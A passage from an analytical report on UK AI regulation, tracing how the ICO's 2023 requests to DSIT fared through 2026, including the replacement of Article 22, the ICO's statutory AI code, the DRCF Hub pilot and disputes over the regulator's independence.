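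DSIT was cautious about introducing the duty, mainly because it saw a voluntary approach as easier to adapt while the framework was still taking shape. In paragraph 109 it still anticipated introducing the duty after a period without one, but in paragraph 110 it said it would evaluate whether a duty was "necessary and effective". It wanted to look first at the plans it had asked regulators to publish by 30 April 2024, which were to cover their work on the principles, the risks in their sectors, their skills and their intentions for the next 12 months. It would also consider its review of regulators' powers and its wider approach to AI legislation.

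The last of these had become more important since the white paper. DSIT now accepted that regulators can struggle to enforce existing rules against developers of the most capable general-purpose AI, although it cited the ICO's enforcement as an example of what data protection law can do. Privacy Laws & Business' *No AI law for now but recognition that it may be needed* reported this as the government's first recognition that such developers might need binding rules. Requiring regulators to consider the principles would not have solved the enforcement problem, because it would have given them no new powers over companies. In a written statement to Parliament, the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan (2024), argued that legislating too soon could stifle innovation and burden businesses.

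Sanchez-Graells objected that DSIT had set no date for deciding whether the voluntary approach had worked, which would make it very hard to press for a legal duty later. Sanchez-Graells also questioned how DSIT could refuse to rush that duty while giving regulators less than three months to publish their plans. The second objection is weaker because describing existing work is easier than complying with a new legal duty. The first is harder to answer because DSIT listed the evidence it would examine but did not say what finding would lead it to legislate.

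The delay spared the ICO from having to show that it had considered the government's version of fairness while enforcing its own under the UK GDPR. But it also left other regulators free to ignore the advice to align their definitions with the ICO's.

### Whether the ICO influenced the answer

Several of these decisions match the ICO's requests, but DSIT may have had other reasons for them. DSIT analysed 359 written replies after removing duplicates, blanks and spam, and summarised them by question. Its response does not cite the ICO's submission, though it mentions the ICO's guidance, enforcement, part in the DRCF and forthcoming plan. The ICO is also missing from the list of respondents, but that list covers only people and organisations that used the online survey and agreed to DSIT's privacy terms. DSIT counted another 150 replies sent by email, so the omission doesn't show that DSIT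 overlooked the ICO.

Other regulators had made similar points. At roundtables with DSIT, they said that the central function should not infringe their independence, that government guidance should not duplicate or contradict their work, and that they needed adequate resources. The white paper had proposed a central pool of AI experts for regulators to share, and more than three quarters of those who answered a question about it were in favour. DSIT nevertheless sought a different model for spending the £10 million, because regulators had said they needed help that was specific to their fields and respected their independence. The ICO may well have contributed to that feedback, but DSIT did not report which regulator said what.

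The Hub came more from the DRCF's own work than from the ICO's submission. The DRCF had paid for research on joint advice with a grant from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which the government had launched in November 2022, before the white paper. The DRCF said the innovators it consulted wanted "streamlined access to joined-up, tailored regulatory support", and it announced the Hub in September 2023. DSIT attributed its decision to fund the Hub to both this research and the consultation. The ICO probably influenced the Hub more through its part in the DRCF's work than through its written response.

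DSIT also listed the ICO's updated guidance on fairness among the work that regulators had set out since the white paper. The ICO had published that update in March 2023, the same month as the white paper, which was too early for the framework to have affected it.

Contestability is the most likely case of direct influence, because DSIT's statement that developers and deployers are responsible closely follows the ICO's objection. However, DSIT had worked on the guidance with several regulators, and the white paper had already told regulators to encourage organisations to offer their own routes for contesting outcomes. The ICO's correction on Article 22 would have been better evidence, because it rested on the ICO's reading of a law it enforces, but DSIT dropped the disputed sentence without explanation. DSIT may have accepted the correction, or seen no point in explaining a provision that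 it expected Parliament to replace.

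## What became of the requests between 2024 and 2026

The ICO published its AI strategy in April 2024, as DSIT had asked. The law firm RPC's *UK AI regulation* (2025) reports that the regulators' strategies varied in breadth and detail but shared some themes, including plans to research how consumers and organisations use AI and to work more closely with each other, the government and standards bodies. The ICO also began a series of consultations on generative AI in January 2024 and published its response that December.

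DSIT had planned to release the second phase of its own guidance in summer 2024, but RPC noted in March 2025 that it had not yet appeared. Almost two years after asking who would do what, the ICO still had only a partial answer.

Parliament ended its session in May 2024 without passing the DPDI Bill, so the bill lapsed and Article 22 stayed as it was. The government changed after the July election.

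### Automated decisions after Article 22

The new Labour government revived the reform in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025. Many of its changes needed further regulations before they could take effect (DLA Piper, 2026). Section 80, which replaces Article 22, came into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes that the new rules are not retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs an automated rejection issued in January 2026.

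Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government's description of the result as a "more permissive framework". According to the employment law firm Littler, the restriction on solely automated decisions now covers only significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data, such as health data. A recruitment firm whose software rejects applicants without human review therefore in most cases no longer needs their explicit consent, though it still needs a lawful basis for using their data.

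The word "partly" could bring more decisions under the stricter rule than the firm expects. If an applicant mentions a disability on the form and the software takes it into account, the rule may apply to that applicant but not to the others.

As under the DPDI Bill, the organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) stresses that these duties fall on the organisation making the decision, even if it bought the software. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher.

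In its draft guidance, the ICO describes the new law as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. This is almost exactly the reform the ICO supported in 2022. But a right of challenge helps only people who know that software made the decision. In the ICO's research on recruitment, many employers were probably not telling candidates this adequately, according to Arnold & Porter.

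The draft guidance also takes a position on explanations, which had divided lawyers under Article 22. The ICO says people must receive information about the actual outcome, including "the specific aspects of their case that influenced it", as quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May. Repeating a privacy notice is not enough. An online retailer that refuses someone credit, for example, would have to identify what in that customer's record led to the refusal, rather than just say that it considers past behaviour and transaction history. This is a stronger requirement than the ICO's 2023 statement that operators must be able to provide a justification, but it is the regulator's reading of the law, and a court could disagree.

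The Act has also made law part of the ICO's 2023 argument that organisations should provide the routes for contesting decisions. According to *The ICO at a turning point*, by Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, organisations have had to handle data protection complaints under a new statutory procedure since 19 June 2026. The procedure covers only data protection, so it offers little to an applicant whose real complaint is discrimination.

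### The 2025 strategy and the guidance that followed

In its AI and biometrics strategy of June 2025, the ICO promised a statutory code of practice for organisations that develop or use AI, as Biometric Update's *New AI and biometrics strategy launched by UK ICO* reports. The ICO also planned to set expectations for automated decisions and to ensure that developers build foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) lawfully and that the police use facial recognition fairly and proportionately.

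The guidance on automated decisions was late. The ICO had promised it by autumn 2025, according to a Mondaq article. It then planned to open a consultation by the end of that year, but Slaughter and May reported in February 2026 that this had also been delayed. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). Arnold & Porter expected the final text that summer, but the ICO does not appear to have published it by early December. By then, organisations had worked under the new law for ten months with only draft guidance on it. The draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), updates older guidance that the ICO plans to withdraw once the new version is final.

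Work with companies produced quicker results. The ICO (2026) said in a March 2026 progress report that employers had cooperated voluntarily with its study of recruitment tools. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that ten AI developers changed their data practices in October after the regulator intervened. The regulator also set out what it expects of generative AI developers, including on transparency, people's rights and the lawful basis for using their data, as Jameson describes in *Mind the gap*.

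The ICO had asked DSIT to reword its fairness principle to cover the development of AI. DSIT never did, but by 2026 the ICO was pressing developers directly under data protection law. This suggests that the ICO needed the amendment less than its response had implied.

### The statutory code

The code began in January 2025, when ministers were asking regulators for ideas to help the economy grow. According to RPC, the ICO proposed a "single set of rules" for organisations developing or using AI. It also offered to help ministers give the rules statutory force. Digital Policy Alert's *Secretary of State issued Data Protection Act 2018* records that the Secretary of State made the necessary regulations on 16 April 2026. They took effect on 12 May.

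The regulations require the regulator to write a code on using personal data to develop and operate AI and automated decision-making, including a section on children's data. They create no new obligations for businesses. Arnold & Porter did not expect the code to take effect until 2027.

A company would not break the law merely by departing from the code, but it would have to persuade a court or the regulator that it had complied with the UK GDPR in some other way. Two descriptions of the code's legal weight differ but can both be right. Arnold & Porter contrasts the code with "non-binding guidance", because courts will have to take it into account and the regulator must consider it when enforcing the law. A minister's letter to Parliament described such codes as "authoritative, non-binding guidance", according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026).

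The arrangement gives the ICO much of what it wanted on guidance. The minister said the government had drafted the regulations "at a high level" so that the ICO, as the independent regulator, could decide what to include in the code. Following the code will also give a business stronger reassurance than a government department's advice could.

In 2023 the ICO recommended guidance for particular sectors and uses, so a single code for the whole economy is not quite what it asked for. Its planned guidance on AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence, and its work on recruitment are closer.

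### What the AI and Digital Hub achieved

The DRCF opened the Hub in April 2024 and ran it for a year. The results in the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) are modest:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications | 30 |
| Full responses | 9 |
| Partial assistance | 11 |
| Published case studies | 8 |
| Time to respond | 93 to 169 days, against a target of eight weeks |
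| Total cost, including set-up | £1,269,248 |

The ICO had wanted advice that kept up with AI development, but the Hub did not provide it. Even the fastest response took more than one and a half times as long as planned. Every regulator involved had to approve each answer, and their procedures and attitudes to risk differed. Some regulators were still developing the policies that applicants asked about. Staff also spent time helping applicants refine their questions.

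The service cost about £63,000 for each innovator who received help. That figure overstates the cost of a permanent service, because it includes set-up, an evaluation and a marketing campaign. It also excludes any benefit to businesses that read the case studies.

The ICO's suggestions for the Hub's design mattered less than expected. The Hub had too few applicants to need the ICO's tests for choosing between projects, partly because few innovators had heard of the Hub. The ICO had also argued that it should cover all digital innovation, but most applicants asked about AI. The Hub's name may have encouraged this, so demand for other advice was not necessarily low.

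The DRCF commissioned the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services to evaluate the pilot. A very small group of innovators told the evaluators that they understood the rules better and had saved time and money, and one company made the UK a priority market after receiving advice. The evaluators recommended continuing the Hub on a slightly larger scale and adding "regulatory sprints", an option they thought would give the best value.

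The DRCF accepted the idea of a mixed service and said it would continue to offer informal advice. In January 2026, the ICO's chief executive told the government that the DRCF's members were also developing a prototype digital library to help innovators find the rules that apply to them (Arnold, 2026). A library could reach far more businesses than the Hub did, but a company could not use it to get an answer about its own product. The ICO has also continued to work on its own sandbox. It found that a statutory sandbox would be feasible, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

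### Coordination, money and the missing AI bill

RPC describes the steering committee as part of the government's plan but does not say whether it met or how DSIT divided the £10 million for regulators, so it is uncertain whether the ICO received any of the money. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", so the steering committee, if it met, had not filled that role.

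In summer 2026, a new government under Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, the department responsible for the central function. The minister for AI now works in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) sponsors the data protection regulator. Coordinating AI policy with data protection now means working across departments as well as regulators.

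The ICO's warning about costs looks well founded, although AI is only part of its workload. Bishop and colleagues report that the ICO received 76,743 data protection complaints in 2025/26, almost double the previous year's total. It assessed and responded to 69.5% of complaints within six months, down from 98.4%. A share of the £10 million would have done little about this, since DSIT intended the money for AI skills and tools. The delays also weaken the new rules on automated decisions, because people who complain to the ICO after a company refuses to help them may wait more than six months for a response.

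The duty to have due regard to the five principles needed legislation. An AI bill could have created this duty, but the Labour government instead designed its bill to make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments binding for the most advanced models. RPC reported that ministers had delayed the bill from late 2024 to summer 2025. In November 2026, Privacy Laws & Business wrote that the "long-promised AI Bill has not appeared".

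Ministers have instead sought powers through other legislation. In October 2026, the government proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause would not require regulators to consider the five principles.

Parliamentary committees want more than this. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI bill and a new regulator, which DSIT had rejected in 2023. The committee argued that gaps in the law leave some people harmed by AI without redress, much as critics of the white paper had warned. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps, including the lack of a legal power to examine AI models and weak routes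 to redress. Some of these gaps concern the safety of advanced models, and the ICO could not close them however well it enforced data protection law.

### The ministers' letter and the ICO's answer

On 28 January 2026, the government asked regulators for plans again. The DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) lists 19 recipients, including the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the FCA, but not Ofcom, the DRCF's fourth member. Each letter differed slightly, but the published template, by Kendall and Kyle (2026), in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, asked for a plan by May and yearly reports after that. Ministers suggested several steps:

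- Publish guidance on how existing rules apply to AI.
- Make approval processes work for products that receive regular updates.
- Consider how to make anonymised or synthetic data available for AI development.
- Create sandboxes where they would help.

Unlike DSIT's 2024 request for plans, the 2026 template does not mention the five principles. It presents public confidence in AI's safety as a condition for adoption, and asks regulators to report how they have enabled "innovation and growth driven by AI". The government still relied on requests rather than a legal duty, but their purpose had shifted towards growth.

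The ICO (2026) replied on 29 May, saying it wanted consumers to trust AI and businesses to know how data protection law applies to AI. Wiggin's *ICO outlines its role in enabling AI-powered innovation* lists the main commitments: the statutory code, guidance on AI agents, work with technology companies on personalised services, and a guide for the public on sharing personal data with AI tools. The ICO also planned a resource to help small businesses and public bodies check AI products before buying them, and said it would "streamline and rebrand" its sandbox and innovation services, according to Carey's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*.

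The ICO acknowledged in its summary that much of this was already under way. Wiggin's and Carey's accounts and Biometric Update's *UK ICO plans guidance to build public confidence in AI, biometrics deployments* do not mention a commitment on anonymised or synthetic data. The ICO promised more detail in a new AI strategy "in the coming months", but it does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

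### Growth and the regulator's independence

The ICO insisted in 2023 that regulators should write guidance independently of government. Under the 2026 template, each regulator was asked to "work closely" with its sponsor department and DSIT on its plan, and to identify changes that would remove barriers to AI adoption. Ministers did not tell the ICO what its guidance should say. But a regulator that must report every year on its contribution to growth has a reason to prefer work that businesses will welcome, because an investigation that stops a popular product is harder to present as a success.

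In *Reset the ICO*, Open Rights Group argues that the regulator is already too close to government. It accuses the ICO of acting as a "critical friend to government" and issuing weak reprimands instead of fines. By its count, the ICO took regulatory action in only one of 25,582 complaints in 2024. More than 70 organisations and experts have joined its call for an inquiry.

This evidence concerns enforcement, and it does not show that requests about growth caused the problem. The ICO was already describing its approach as "light-touch" in 2022, well before ministers sent the letters. The requests could still make the ICO more cautious than it already was.

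The ICO's general defence is that protection and growth support each other. In its May 2026 letter, it argued that its role in AI development is to inspire confidence in responsible use, Biometric Update reports. According to Bishop and colleagues, the ICO also said in its 2025/26 annual report that the number of investigations and fines is a poor measure of success, and that changing organisations' behaviour matters more. The changes made by ten AI developers support that argument. The ICO also issued eight fines under the UK GDPR that year, totalling £32.4 million, and was investigating the AI chatbot Grok. Yet it formally investigated only 2% of the data breaches reported to it, which makes the critics' concern understandable.

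The statutory code is evidence against the critics' fears about the ICO's independence. The ICO proposed it during an exchange about growth, and it will give courts a standard to consider when people challenge the use of their data. How strong that evidence is will depend on what the ICO writes in the code.

The Information Commission will finish the code. It replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers, as announced in DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). A board now shares responsibility for decisions that had legally belonged to one commissioner. This may make the regulator less dependent on one person, but the Secretary of State appoints the board's non-executive members.

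The last commissioner, John Edwards, resigned in June after an independent investigation upheld multiple allegations about his conduct. In November, the Secretary of State announced a wider review of the organisation's culture and governance, led by the barrister Karon Monaghan. Monaghan will also examine the Commission's relationship with DCMS, according to *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance* (Nandy, 2026).
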